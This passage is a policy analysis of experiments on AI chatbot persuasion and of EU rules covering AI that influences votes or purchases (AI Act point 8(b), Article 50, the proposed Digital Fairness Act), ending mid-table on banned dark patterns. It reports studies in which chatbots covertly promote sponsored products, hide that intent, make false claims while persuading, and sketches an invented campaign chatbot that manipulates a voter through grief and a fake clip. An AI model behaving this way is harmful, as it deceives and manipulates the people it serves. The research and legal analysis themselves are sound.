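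The team contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after most of the conversations about policy. Among the 2,782 who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. More of the effect remained in studies with shorter follow-up periods. In the 2025 study, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) found that a chatbot arguing for immigration kept more than half of its effect for five weeks.

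This matters more to a campaign than to a shop, because a voter's changed opinion has to last until election day and a customer's only until they pay. In the invented case, however, the chatbot talks to the woman about the hospital a few days before the vote, which leaves little time for the effect to fade.

### Facts, tailoring and falsehoods

In the 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues randomly gave the models one of eight sets of instructions. Models told to concentrate on facts and evidence were 27% more persuasive than models told only to be as persuasive as they could. Models told to appeal to people's moral values, or to use "deep canvassing", in which the persuader draws out a voter's own experiences, were less persuasive than those given the basic instruction. Each additional factual claim was associated with a further shift of about 0.3 points.

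Tailoring messages to each participant made them only slightly more persuasive. The researchers gave some models a participant's initial opinion and reasons, and trained others on details such as age, gender and party. These methods raised persuasion by 0.4 points on average, and none raised it by more than one point. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, likewise found that messages tailored to individual Americans were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

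If this result holds outside experiments, the EU's Political Advertising Regulation places its strictest limits on a technique that adds little persuasive power. The limits still protect privacy and make it harder for a campaign to identify the people it wants to keep from voting. None of these experiments gave a model anything comparable to the woman's month of conversations about her father, her sleep and her rent.

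The models were less accurate when they were more persuasive. Fact-checking in the 2025 study rated 81% of their claims as accurate overall. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate when the researchers told it to concentrate on facts, compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers estimated that nearly 30% of claims were inaccurate in the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions.

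The false claims may have been a by-product of making so many claims. When the researchers told one model to use invented information, it made more false claims but did not persuade significantly more people. Similarly, in the later study with debaters, the number of checkable claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. When more of the claims were wrong, participants were almost no more likely to feel that their partner had made things up.

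In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued for or against it. The models could substantially raise or lower belief, but an instruction to give only accurate information made them far worse at promoting conspiracies. This result probably differs from the previous finding because a model can find plenty of true facts on either side of a tax policy, but few supporting the claim that the moon landing was faked.

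A ban on false claims should therefore help most when the conclusion itself is false. It would remove the chatbot's best argument for the sleep programme, the supposed protection against heart attacks, but do much less to weaken the case for a candidate who really has promised to save the hospital.

Dense factual argument is also hard to fit into any legal definition of manipulation. In the study with debaters, the unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. Each accurate claim looks like rational persuasion on its own, but so many together may leave people no time to weigh them. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that the AI's long, rapid messages may have given participants less chance to think of objections. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (UCPD) prohibits traders from presenting important information unclearly, but a chatbot can overwhelm people even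 when every sentence is clear.

### Signatures and donations

The UCPD and the AI Act's ban on manipulation both concern effects on people's decisions, which opinion ratings on a 100-point scale don't measure. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) came closer to the evidence these laws require. The researchers recruited 14,779 British adults and tested whether models could persuade them to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and child poverty. To sign, participants had to go to a separate website and enter a name and email address. Compared with a chat about a neutral topic, the persuasive conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

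In the second experiment, arguing from information about the issue was no longer the most effective strategy. Of the eight strategies tested, it changed opinions more than most but produced the fewest extra signatures, at 16.2 points. Helping people plan how they would act added 21.2 points, and starting with small requests before making larger ones added 20.6. A model free to combine all the strategies added 23.7. The differences are modest, and even the weakest strategy worked well.

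The researchers found no correlation between a strategy's effect on opinions and its effect on signatures. They compared only eight strategies in one experiment and 15 combinations of model and instructions in the other, so they could have missed a moderate correlation. Still, regulators should be careful about using opinion studies to predict purchases or votes.

The conversations changed opinions mainly among people who did not support the cause, but won signatures mainly from people who already supported it. A campaign chatbot might likewise gain more by getting sympathetic people to vote than by converting opponents. If it only reminded supporters to vote, it could change an election result, but it would be hard to say that it had distorted anyone's judgement.

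Donations are closer to purchases. In the last experiment of the study with debaters, AI and professional canvassers asked people to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers by 7 pence. The canvassers worked for a firm that had raised money for the same charity for years, though here they had to type their appeals. About four and a half months later, the team offered participants another bonus and found no lasting effect from either, but a seller can benefit from a single payment without one.

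### One model in politics, finance and health

Google DeepMind's study of Gemini 3 Pro allows a more direct comparison between politics and products. Akbulut and colleagues counted the model's manipulative cues and separately measured what participants then believed and did.

One version of the model had explicit instructions to use the cues, while the other had only its covert goal and instructions not to deceive anyone. The comparison group read cards that also favoured one side, so the results show what a conversation added to one-sided reading, not how it compared with reading nothing.

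| Outcome | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthening an existing view | Both models beat the cards. | Both beat the cards, and explicit instructions worked better. | The model without explicit instructions did worse than the cards. |
| Reversing a view | Both beat the cards. | Both beat the cards. | Only the model with explicit instructions beat the cards. |
| Agreeing to act | Both won more petition signatures. | No significant difference in requests to see an adviser | No significant difference in requests to see an adviser |
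| Giving up money | No significant difference in donations | Both led more people to invest. | No significant difference in paid trials |

Results in one field did not reliably predict results in the others. The model persuaded people to give signatures but not donations, and to invest but not to make appointments with an adviser. In health, it changed some views but did not significantly change what people did. A company that had tested its model only on politics could not use the results to show that the model was safe for selling investments.

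The experiment's setup may explain why participants seemed to resist persuasion about their health. The health cards showed purported quotes from people who had tried the supplements, and these cards worked unusually well on their own. Participants also found the model more repetitive and less helpful on health, perhaps because its safeguards made it cautious. A company that removed those safeguards to sell a sleep programme might get different results.

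Explicitly instructing the AI to manipulate people made no significant difference in politics, but it changed more minds on one measure in finance and one in health. This could mean that manipulation works better in commerce, but the evidence is thin because the researchers did not count manipulative cues in the finance and health conversations.

In the policy conversations, appeals to fear or guilt were associated with less change in beliefs and behaviour, while disparaging other people and making participants doubt the world around them were associated with more change in beliefs. These are only correlations, and the model may have used guilt when someone was already resisting. People in India often responded differently from people in Britain and the United States. None of the three countries is in the EU, so European courts would have to be cautious with all of these results.

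### Hidden sponsors in a bookshop and a bank

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested a situation much like the hidden sponsor in the sleep programme case. They asked 2,012 Americans who regularly read ebooks to choose one from a catalogue of about 5,500, using either a search engine or a chatbot running on one of five leading models. The researchers randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored, so someone choosing blindly would pick a sponsored one about 20% of the time.

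| How participants shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine that placed sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that placed them first but described them neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to promote them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to promote them and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

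The detection score is an average across participants. Each person's score is the share of the books they named as promoted that were actually sponsored, or zero if they noticed no bias. Talking to a chatbot made little difference unless it was instructed to sell. With that instruction in place, the label and warning reduced the chatbot's success by less than six points, which could be due to chance. Telling the chatbot to hide its intentions made it less persuasive but harder to detect.

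The chatbots rarely invented facts. They praised the sponsored books, and they raised doubts about the other books or described them flatly. Raising doubts and flat description had the strongest links to people's choices. Tailoring the pitch to the person came third, in contrast to its small effect on political opinions. These links do not prove that the tactics caused the choices, because the chatbots chose their tactics as each conversation developed.

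In consumer law, concealment and influence usually occur together, but labeling sponsored products removes the concealment and leaves most of the influence. The regulator loses its easiest case and would then have to show that lukewarm descriptions of rival products mislead people, even though every word may be accurate.

It would also struggle to show harm. Participants could swap their book for $1, and those persuaded by a chatbot kept it about as often as everyone else. When the researchers revealed the sponsorship, the share keeping the book fell by about five percentage points in the groups that had faced active persuasion. Some people evidently minded, but they had lost very little, since the books were cheap and participants had no reason to worry about their finances.

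Evidence Investor's *When AI financial advice misleads by design* (2026) reports an experiment in which 3,700 people chose between two funds that tracked the same index, one of which paid more in every possible outcome. When a chatbot promoted the worse fund, the share who chose the better one fell from 64% to 34%. Telling people that the bank had a financial interest in their choice made no difference. A chatbot that did this with people's savings could meet the AI Act's requirement of significant harm and also break consumer law.

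These commercial effects look much larger than the political ones. Active selling raised the share of people choosing a sponsored book by nearly 39 percentage points over search. In the political experiments, the share signing a petition rose by about 20 points, and views of American presidential candidates shifted by four points on a scale. The measures are too different for a strict ranking, but people shopping for an unfamiliar book have few reasons to resist a suggestion, while most voters already have a view of the candidates. Commerce may therefore be both where the law is strictest about deception and where a single conversation can change the most decisions.

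### Labels in politics

Labels on political messages have not done much better. *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a survey experiment with more than 1,500 Americans. Messages about public policies changed participants' views by almost ten points, whether the label said an AI or a human expert had written them, and most participants believed the labels. Companies that tell people they are talking to a machine, as the AI Act requires, should not expect this to make the machine less persuasive.

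Telling people whose interests a chatbot serves may be more useful than telling them it is an AI. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* tested whether ChatGPT could correct people's misconceptions about economics, and found that it was less persuasive when people thought it was politically biased. A notice that a campaign had paid for a chatbot's answers might therefore make voters more sceptical, although the bank's customers ignored a similar warning. Researchers would need to test the notice itself, which could also make people distrust accurate answers, as perceived bias apparently did in this study.

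### Eight weeks of ordinary use

Most of these experiments paid people to discuss a topic they had not chosen, whereas a voter outside a study can close the app. Most participants in the 2025 study stayed longer than the two exchanges required for payment, but they had volunteered for a survey. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, note that most research on AI persuasion enforces exposure and does not address whether people consider such campaigning legitimate.

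Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups. The first group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an unmodified chatbot. The third did the same, then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert persuasion changed opinions by the equivalent of one percentage point on a yes-or-no question, while the single open conversation changed them by 21 points.

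The researchers conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because chatbots cannot force users into a political argument. This is a strong point about everyday use, but the result does not show that secrecy weakens an argument. People may rarely have raised the policy, giving the covert chatbot few chances to argue. That limit would not apply if someone asked a chatbot for voting advice the night before an election.

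Sellers also seldom have to wait for a good moment to persuade. Someone who asks a shopping assistant for a book has already chosen the subject and intends to make a decision, so a sponsor can reach her as she decides. This timing may matter more than any technique in distinguishing commerce from politics, and it would make hidden sponsorship a more urgent problem in shopping than in politics for most of the year.

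Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that evidence of AI persuasion in the real world is missing, even though every campaign and intelligence agency has access to the technology. Simon (2026) writes in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* that it may be hard to turn AI's persuasive ability into real influence. Experiments alone do not show that chatbots have swung an election, but private conversations and secret ballots would hide much of the evidence. A shift of one percentage point, if it carried over to votes, could decide a close race. It would still be a weak basis for a case under the AI Act, which requires an appreciable effect on people's decisions.

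### When AI rewrites what people tell each other

AI can also influence opinion without being told to persuade anyone. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, studied tools that polish or explain people's social media posts. They gave nine language models human-written texts on 13 contested topics, with instructions to preserve the meaning. The models still tended to shift the opinions in a consistent direction, for example towards gun control and against atheism.

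The researchers then used a mathematical model to work out what could happen if such a tool edited posts across a whole network. Opinions run from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour), and each person repeatedly updates hers:

new opinion = *s* × original opinion + (1 − *s*) × average opinion that her contacts appear to hold

Here *s* is her stubbornness, the weight she gives her original opinion. The AI changes only how her contacts' opinions appear, moving each one part of the way towards a fixed point. Suppose everyone starts at 0.5 and has a stubbornness of 20%, and the AI moves each post a tenth of the way towards 1. A single edit turns 0.5 into 0.55. But people respond to the edited posts, the AI edits their responses, and average opinion eventually settles at about 0.64, nearly three times as far from 0.5 as a single edit would move it.

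In this part of the study, the researchers calculated changes in opinion rather than observing them. They assumed that people take edited posts at face value and keep adjusting their opinions to one another's. Their simulations used data from real social networks, which makes the network structure more realistic but does not test whether people would react that way. Their evidence of bias in the tools is stronger. They tested the "Explain this post" feature on X by giving Grok posts about abortion, and found that it supplied supportive context more often for posts against abortion than for posts in favour of abortion rights. They traced this to one guideline that X had given the model.

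Tsirtsis and colleagues suggest that existing EU law may not be enough to address the effect, and much of it is probably lawful. Nobody is selling anything, so the UCPD would not normally apply. An edited post is unlikely to count as political advertising unless it has a sponsor or is designed to influence a vote. The AI Act's ban on manipulation would require significant harm, and each edit may change only a few words. The Digital Services Act offers more because it requires very large platforms to assess and reduce systemic risks to civic discourse. A platform could test its editing tool on matching posts from both sides and rewrite any guideline that favoured one, without anyone having to prove that a particular reader had changed her mind.

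## The EU's high-risk category for AI that influences votes, 2024–2026

The EU AI Act has one category specifically for elections. Annex III of the Act lists "high-risk" uses of AI, which are legal if companies meet duties on safety, documentation and human oversight. Point 8(b) of the list covers AI intended to influence votes. Classification depends on what a system is intended to do, so an authority would not need evidence of real-world effects, which has been hard to get from persuasion experiments. But the duties start only in December 2027, and companies can say that their chatbots are intended for other purposes.

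### Purpose and exposure

In the text that the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, point 8(b) covers any AI system that is "intended to be used for influencing the outcome" of a vote, or to affect how people vote. It leaves out systems whose output people do not encounter directly, such as tools for organising a campaign. A system must therefore meet two conditions:

1. Its intended purpose is to influence the result of an election or referendum, or how people vote in one.
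2. People are directly exposed to its output.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, explain how the Commission interprets these conditions. Voting behaviour includes staying at home or casting a blank ballot. Point 8(b) covers local as well as European elections, whether a party, an advocacy group or somebody else uses the system. The system does not have to succeed in influencing the vote. Unlike the Act's ban on manipulation, point 8(b) does not depend on harm.

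Annex III has no equivalent category for AI intended to influence purchases. It does list systems that assess people's creditworthiness or price their life and health insurance, so an AI system that scores a customer for a loan is high-risk, but one that persuades her to apply is not. A sales chatbot could still be high-risk for another reason, for example if it detected customers' emotions from their voices. The Commission can add uses only within the eight areas that Annex III already names, so a general category for AI that sells would probably need new legislation.

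A reasonable explanation for the difference is that consumer law already prohibits traders from misleading or pressuring buyers, with or without AI, while the EU has no general ban on misleading voters. But the high-risk category does not fill that gap, because it does not prohibit misleading people.

### What the draft guidelines include

The Commission's draft gives examples on both sides of the line.

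| System | High-risk? | The Commission's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Software that targets and delivers political advertisements | Yes | Its purpose is to influence voters' opinions. |
| A campaign's chatbot that argues for a candidate or policy | Yes | Its purpose is to win support from the people who talk to it. |
| An AI voting advice tool that matches users with parties | Yes | Its personal recommendations can steer voters towards a party. |
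| A general recommender system that sometimes shows political posts | No | Any influence on votes is incidental. |
| A tool that schedules rallies or predicts donations | No | Voters do not encounter its output. |
| A tool that drafts slogans for party staff to review | No | It only helps to prepare campaign material. |
| A tool that checks the tone of campaign texts written by people | Possibly, but the provider can claim an exemption | It only improves work that a person has already done. |
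| An election authority's chatbot that explains when and where to vote | No | It gives neutral information. |

The tone checker is exempt under Article 6(3) of the Act, which removes listed systems from the high-risk category if they pose no significant risk because they perform only minor or preparatory tasks. The exemption does not cover systems that profile people, so much of the software for targeting political advertisements should stay in the category.

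It is odd that a tool that polishes a person's slogan may fall within point 8(b) and need an exemption, while one that writes the slogan from scratch is outside it altogether. The Commission says the second tool is not intended to influence an election, but few parties would want slogans for any other purpose. The better reason for excluding it is that its output goes through party staff before it reaches voters. A campaign could still generate thousands of personal letters, have a volunteer glance at each one and stay outside the category. Research has found that conversations with an AI persuade people more than messages it has written, which gives some support for regulating the chatbot more strictly than the letters.

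The Act required the Commission to publish these guidelines by 2 February 2026. According to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, the Commission extended its consultation on the draft to 23 July and planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year. It had apparently not adopted one by early December. The final guidelines will not bind the courts, but national authorities will probably use them as a starting point.

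### Chatbots that can talk about anything

Most people who ask an AI how to vote use a general-purpose chatbot, not a campaign's. In its draft, the European Commission says such a chatbot is not high-risk if it has "sufficient safeguards" against influencing elections. It could refuse to give voting advice, or provide only neutral facts, such as how to register and where to find the parties' official websites. This implies that a chatbot without such safeguards may be high-risk, although the Commission does not say so directly.

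The European Partnership for Democracy, which campaigns for stronger protection of elections, reads the passage that way. In *Intentionality Unlocked* (2026), the group welcomes the idea but complains that the Commission's drafting obscures it. It also asks which safeguards would be enough.

The idea does not fit the rest of the draft very well. Elsewhere the Commission says that the provider defines a system's intended purpose, and that a system must be aimed at electoral influence, "not merely be incidentally capable of it". A company that has failed to stop its chatbot from recommending parties has not necessarily intended it to do so. The Commission could reply that if a company knows people ask for voting advice and lets its chatbot answer, it has accepted giving such advice as one of the product's purposes. A court might find this convincing for a company that advertises help with difficult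 decisions. It would be less convincing for one whose terms of use exclude voting advice, although such a term is hardly a sufficient safeguard if the chatbot still recommends parties.

In the invented case, the campaign pays the company that runs the chatbot, so influencing votes becomes one of the chatbot's purposes. The operator would then probably have the duties of a high-risk provider, while the supplier of the underlying general-purpose model would not. Secrecy makes the political purpose harder to establish, because the Act defines a system's purpose by the provider's instructions, advertising and technical documentation. If all of these describe a friendly companion, the operator can deny any political purpose. An authority that obtained the contract with the campaign would have a good answer, because the underlying objectives matter under the Commission's draft, but it would first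 need a reason to ask for the contract.

### How well chatbots advise voters

Before the Dutch parliamentary election of 29 October 2025, the country's data protection authority tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Mistral's Le Chat as voting advisers. It gave each chatbot fictitious voter profiles and asked which three parties matched each profile best. Al Jazeera's *Don’t ask AI for advice on how to vote, Dutch watchdog warns* (2025) gives the total as 1,500 profiles, but Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien (2025), in *Fact check*, report 200 for each party in parliament, which would make about 3,000. The authority compared the results with those of StemWijzer and Kieskompas, two established online tools that match people's views with the parties' positions.

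The chatbots put one of two parties first in more than 56% of cases, and one chatbot did so in over 80%, according to the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens press release *AP warns* (2025). DutchNews.nl's *Chatbots make “unreliable” voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025) reports that the far-right PVV came first in 30% of cases and the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA in 25%. If the profiles were spread evenly over 15 parties, those two should have come first about 13% of the time. The chatbots almost never suggested some smaller parties, such as the Christian Democrats (CDA), even for profiles that matched their views exactly.

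Nobody seems to have intended this. Joost van der Burgt, who managed the project, told Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien that a language model may pick the party that looks like a safe choice for someone on the left or right, and may fail to tell similar parties apart. The two favourites were also the parties that forecasters expected to win the most seats.

The test shows that the advice was poor, but not that it changed the election. D66, a centrist party that the chatbots rarely put first, won the most votes, and the CDA more than tripled its seats. *Don't ask AI for election advice* (University of Amsterdam, 2025) reports a survey of 1,220 Dutch citizens in which about one in ten said they were likely to ask AI for voting advice. That is enough people to affect a close race if the errors all favour the same parties. Real users may also describe themselves less completely than the test profiles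 did, which could make the advice worse.

The companies have replaced the models of October 2025, but later tests found similar problems:

- Before the Dutch municipal elections of March 2026, the authority tested five chatbots. Less than 1% of their recommendations named a specific local party, according to Beeble's *The Blind Spot in the Booth*, a blog post by a technology company.
- In Denmark, University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026) reports that all the most popular chatbots tended to favour certain parties when asked whom to vote for.

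Dedicated AI tools can fail too. Keus.nl, a voting aid for the Dutch municipal elections that ran on Anthropic's Claude, was central to press reports about AI tools that gave wrong information and recommended parties that were not standing. Its creator took it offline. When a member of parliament asked who could act against such tools, the interior minister replied in Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Bikker (ChristenUnie)* (2026) that no Dutch authority had the power to do so when they were unreliable or opaque. He added that the state had so far kept out of voting aids to remain neutral in elections.

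The Dutch data protection authority wants general chatbots to refuse requests for voting advice, much as they refuse to help people make weapons. It thinks AI systems that do give such advice should meet the high-risk requirements. Refusing is the cheapest option for a company, and under the Commission's draft, a chatbot that refuses is not high-risk. But voters then lose a source of help. Jianlong Zhu, a researcher at Saarland University, told Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien that users of traditional voting tools often click at random when they do not understand a statement, whereas a chatbot can explain it. In his team's research, participants without a university degree were more likely to enjoy using the chatbot and to feel better informed afterwards.

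Some developers have looked for a compromise. Wahl.chat, launched before Germany's federal election of February 2025, draws on party manifestos and tells users when a party has not addressed a subject. Its founder, Michel Schimpf, acknowledged that determined users could still get biased answers from it. A chatbot at Tilburg University avoids that risk by giving only answers that researchers have written.

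Under the Commission's draft, a tool that only explains the parties' positions could count as neutral information, while one that uses AI to name the user's closest match would be high-risk. If StemWijzer and similar questionnaires use fixed scoring, they are probably outside the Act because they are not AI systems.

### What a high-risk provider must do

Before putting a high-risk system on the market, a provider must:

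- identify the foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and reduce them
- use suitable data to train and test the system
- prepare technical documentation and make the system keep logs automatically
- give deployers clear instructions
- design the system so that people can oversee it effectively
- make it suitably accurate, robust and secure

The provider of an election system checks its own compliance, without an outside inspector, and registers the system in an EU database. The provider must then monitor how the system performs and report serious incidents. Deployers, such as a party that buys a campaign chatbot, must follow the provider's instructions and assign competent people to supervise the system. Fines can reach €15 million or, for a company, 3% of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher. This is less than half the maximum for a banned practice.

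These duties suit voting advice tools well. A provider that had tested its tool on profiles for every party, as the Dutch authority did, would have found that the tool hardly ever recommended the Christian Democrats. The accuracy requirement would then oblige the provider to fix the problem.

The high-risk rules are a poorer fit for a campaign chatbot. The European Commission says they should make systems "perform accurately and as intended", but a campaign intends its chatbot to win votes. The Commission calls political influence legitimate if it complies with other laws, and describes the AI Act as product safety law. So none of the six techniques in the invented case is illegal just because the system is high-risk. The provider would have to consider the risk that its chatbot gives people the wrong voting date, since that threatens their right to vote. It might also have to address invented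 facts. But nothing in the list above clearly prevents a chatbot from bringing up a voter's dead father to frighten her, or from telling her it had thought she cared about families like her own.

Human supervision would not prevent this either, because nobody can follow thousands of private conversations at once. Supervisors could read a sample and switch the system off if they found something alarming. The logs may be more useful, since an authority investigating manipulation needs to know what a chatbot told people. However, the Act does not clearly require providers to keep full transcripts, and storing conversations about people's political views creates a privacy risk.

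### The dispute over intent

In *Is election integrity integral to the Artificial Intelligence Act?*, published soon after the Act became law, the European Partnership for Democracy called the intent requirement an important loophole because many systems that affect elections have other purposes. Software that delivers advertisements, for example, can promote shoes as easily as candidates. The group also doubted that targeting software would always meet the exposure condition, since another system may deliver the advertisement.

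The Commission's draft answered much of this criticism by including ad targeting and voting advice tools, and the European Partnership for Democracy acknowledged in 2026 that the scope was much broader than expected. The group still wanted to add recommender systems that a company has specifically tuned to promote or suppress election content. Its other main request concerned voter analytics, the kind of modelling that Cambridge Analytica sold. The draft excludes public opinion research that only informs people, but the group argues that the same analysis should count as high-risk when its results feed directly into messages to voters.

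The draft already partly does this. Under its general principles, authorities should assess linked AI systems as a whole if they serve a high-risk purpose together, so that a company cannot avoid the rules by splitting its product into parts. A model that scores voters' personalities and passes the scores to an advertising system could therefore be high-risk. But a consultancy that sold the scores as a list, for a campaign to use however it liked, might still fall outside the category. Including analytics in such cases would close this gap, though the Political Advertising Regulation already restricts the use of personal data to target online political advertisements.

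There is also a good case for keeping the category narrow. A provider has to classify its system before releasing it, when it knows what the system is for but cannot know how it will affect an election. If classification depended on effects, almost any search engine, news app or chatbot could become high-risk. The burden of compliance would also fall on small organisations, such as a local party whose volunteers build a chatbot to explain its programme. The Digital Services Act already requires the largest platforms to assess risks to elections, whatever their systems are for.

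These are strong arguments against a test based on effects alone, but they do not justify relying entirely on a provider's stated purpose. The Commission's approach to general chatbots suggests a workable compromise, in which a company is responsible for uses it can plainly foresee and could prevent. After the Dutch test, no large provider could credibly claim that it did not expect people to ask for voting advice. This compromise would have a firmer legal basis if it were in the Act itself, because point 8(b) refers only to intended use.

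### Disclosure under Article 50

Article 50 of the Act applies to both selling and campaigning, and to systems that are not high-risk. Its main duties have applied since 2 August 2026:

| Who | Duty | Main exception |
|---|---|---|
| Providers of chatbots | Make sure people know that they are dealing with AI | It is already obvious. |
| Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video | Mark the output so that software can recognise it as AI-made | The system only assists with ordinary editing. |
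| Deployers who publish deepfakes | Disclose that the content is AI-made or AI-altered | Obvious satire, art and fiction need only a notice that does not spoil the work. |
| Deployers who publish AI-written text to inform people about matters of public interest | Disclose that AI wrote it | A person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility. |

The 2026 amendments gave providers of generators already on the market a little longer to add the machine-readable marks.

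Under Article 50, the operator in the invented case would have to make sure the woman knew she was talking to AI, and whoever published the fake clip of the local doctor would have to label it. No one would have to tell her who had paid for the chatbot's advice, which matters more to her decision. The article also does not apply to people who make a deepfake for purely personal purposes. Its softer rule for satire avoids one of the problems that led a court to strike down California's deepfake law.

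Campaigns will have to change their habits considerably to comply. The University of Amsterdam's *New campaign tracker reveals 90% of AI election content has no label* (2026) reports that researchers found 192 posts with AI-generated visuals in ten days of the Dutch municipal campaign, and that 90% had no label. The count was made before Article 50 applied and included simple graphics that would not be deepfakes, so it does not show how many posts would now be illegal.

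### Postponed until December 2027

The duties for high-risk election systems were also originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to postpone them, along with those for the rest of Annex III, to 2 December 2027, as the law firm Arthur Cox explains. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, gives the same date in its summary of the amended Act. The Commission had proposed a delay mainly because the technical standards companies would use to comply were not ready. That is a fair reason, since a duty to be "accurate" means little for a voting advice tool until someone decides how to measure accuracy.

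But the delay covers a busy electoral period. Sweden and Latvia held parliamentary elections in September and October 2026, soon after the original deadline. On the normal timetable, these votes will also take place before the new one:

- Estonia's parliamentary election and the Dutch provincial elections, in March 2027
- France's presidential election and Finland's parliamentary election, in April 2027
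- parliamentary elections in Spain, Slovakia and Poland, later in 2027

A system already on the market by 2 December 2027 will not have to comply with the high-risk rules until its provider significantly changes its design. Chatbots change often, so this exemption should not protect most of them for long, but a provider could argue that each update was too small to count as significant. The next European Parliament elections, due in June 2029, will be the first EU-wide vote under the high-risk rules.

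## The proposed EU ban on manipulative design in commerce, November 2026

On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act, which would ban traders from manipulating consumers through the design of their websites and apps. Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues (2026) gave some of the first academic reactions in *Digitalregeln*, and Christoph Busch, a law professor at Osnabrück, called the proposal the biggest reform of consumer law in 20 years. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU may still change any part of it, and traders would have 12 months to comply after the final text entered into force. The act would not apply to political campaigns, even if they used the same designs.

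### What the 2024 review found

The Commission published its review of consumer law, the Digital Fairness Fitness Check, on 3 October 2024. It covered three directives from 2017 to 2023: the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (UCPD), the Consumer Rights Directive and an older one on unfair contract terms. According to the memorandum that opens the European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), all three were still necessary, and their broad principles had given businesses reasonable certainty. But legislators wrote the UCPD before influencers, in-app purchases and personalised services became common, and the review found gaps and legal doubts that harmed both consumers and businesses.

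*Perspectives for a Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a paper by the German government's consumer affairs advisers, the Sachverständigenrat für Verbraucherfragen, lists dark patterns, influencer marketing, personalised advertising and subscriptions as the main gaps. The review also found weak enforcement and an unclear fit with newer laws such as the Digital Services Act (DSA) and the AI Act. *Towards the Digital Fairness Act*, a checklist from the European consumer organisation BEUC, puts the harm from unfair digital practices at €7.9 billion or more a year.

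Many of these practices were probably illegal already. Itxaso Domínguez de Olazábal, a policy adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights, concedes this but points out that dark patterns spread anyway. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) argues that regulators had to prove unfairness through complex legal assessments, with poor results.

The Commission proposes to keep the UCPD's general tests but move them into a regulation, which would apply directly in place of 27 national versions. It would also add a chapter called "Digital fairness", and any breach of that chapter would be unfair in itself. In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) call the proposal's title a misnomer, because the regulation would also cover selling in shops and on doorsteps. They would name it the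 Unfair Commercial Practices Regulation.

### What Article 10 would ban

Article 10(1) would forbid traders to build or run an online interface "in a manner that is likely to deceive or manipulate consumers" or "otherwise materially distort the economic behaviour of consumers", as quoted in EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). The wording comes largely from Article 25 of the DSA, but Article 10 would apply to every trader with an online interface, not just platforms, so it would cover a company that offers a private chatbot.

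Article 10(1) does not explain what "manipulate" means, and the DSA does not define the word either. A court could read the new ban in two ways:

- Manipulation is a wrong of its own. An authority would have to show only that the design was likely to manipulate people.
- Manipulation is one way of materially distorting economic behaviour. An authority would also have to show that the design was likely to lead consumers to a different decision.

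The word "otherwise" favours the second reading, which would also let courts rely on two decades of UCPD cases. That reading would narrow the ban, though perhaps not by much, because the proposal also counts a wide range of choices as decisions. Under either reading, a subscription at €15 a month would be enough for the ban to apply, because an authority would not have to prove significant harm, which the AI Act's ban on manipulation requires.

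It is also unclear whether Article 10 would cover a chatbot's replies. The DSA defines an online interface as any software, including websites and apps, so a chatbot's app would qualify under a similar definition. A trader could argue that the interface is only the text box and buttons, and that the replies are content. This is a weak argument, because a company shapes the replies through training and instructions much as it shapes a web page through layout. In a companion app, the replies are most of the design. The proposal's article on addictive features also treats certain AI interactions as a design feature, alongside autoplay. If a court excluded the replies from Article 10, the general rules on misleading and aggressive practices would still apply, but the authority would have to meet their harder tests.

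### The list of ten dark patterns

A new part of the annex would ban ten dark patterns in all circumstances. Dolejš reports in *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act* that the full list of banned practices would have 62 entries. Six of the ten appear below, each with an invented equivalent from the sale of the sleep programme.

| Dark pattern | What the chatbot might do |
|---|---|
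| False scarcity | It says that only two places are left this month. |
| Fake notifications | It sends an alert about a message from a sleep coach who does not exist. |
| Presenting refusal as the wrong choice | It says that people who look after their hearts do not turn this down. |
| Making the highlighted option look like the only one | It asks whether she wants to start tonight or tomorrow. |
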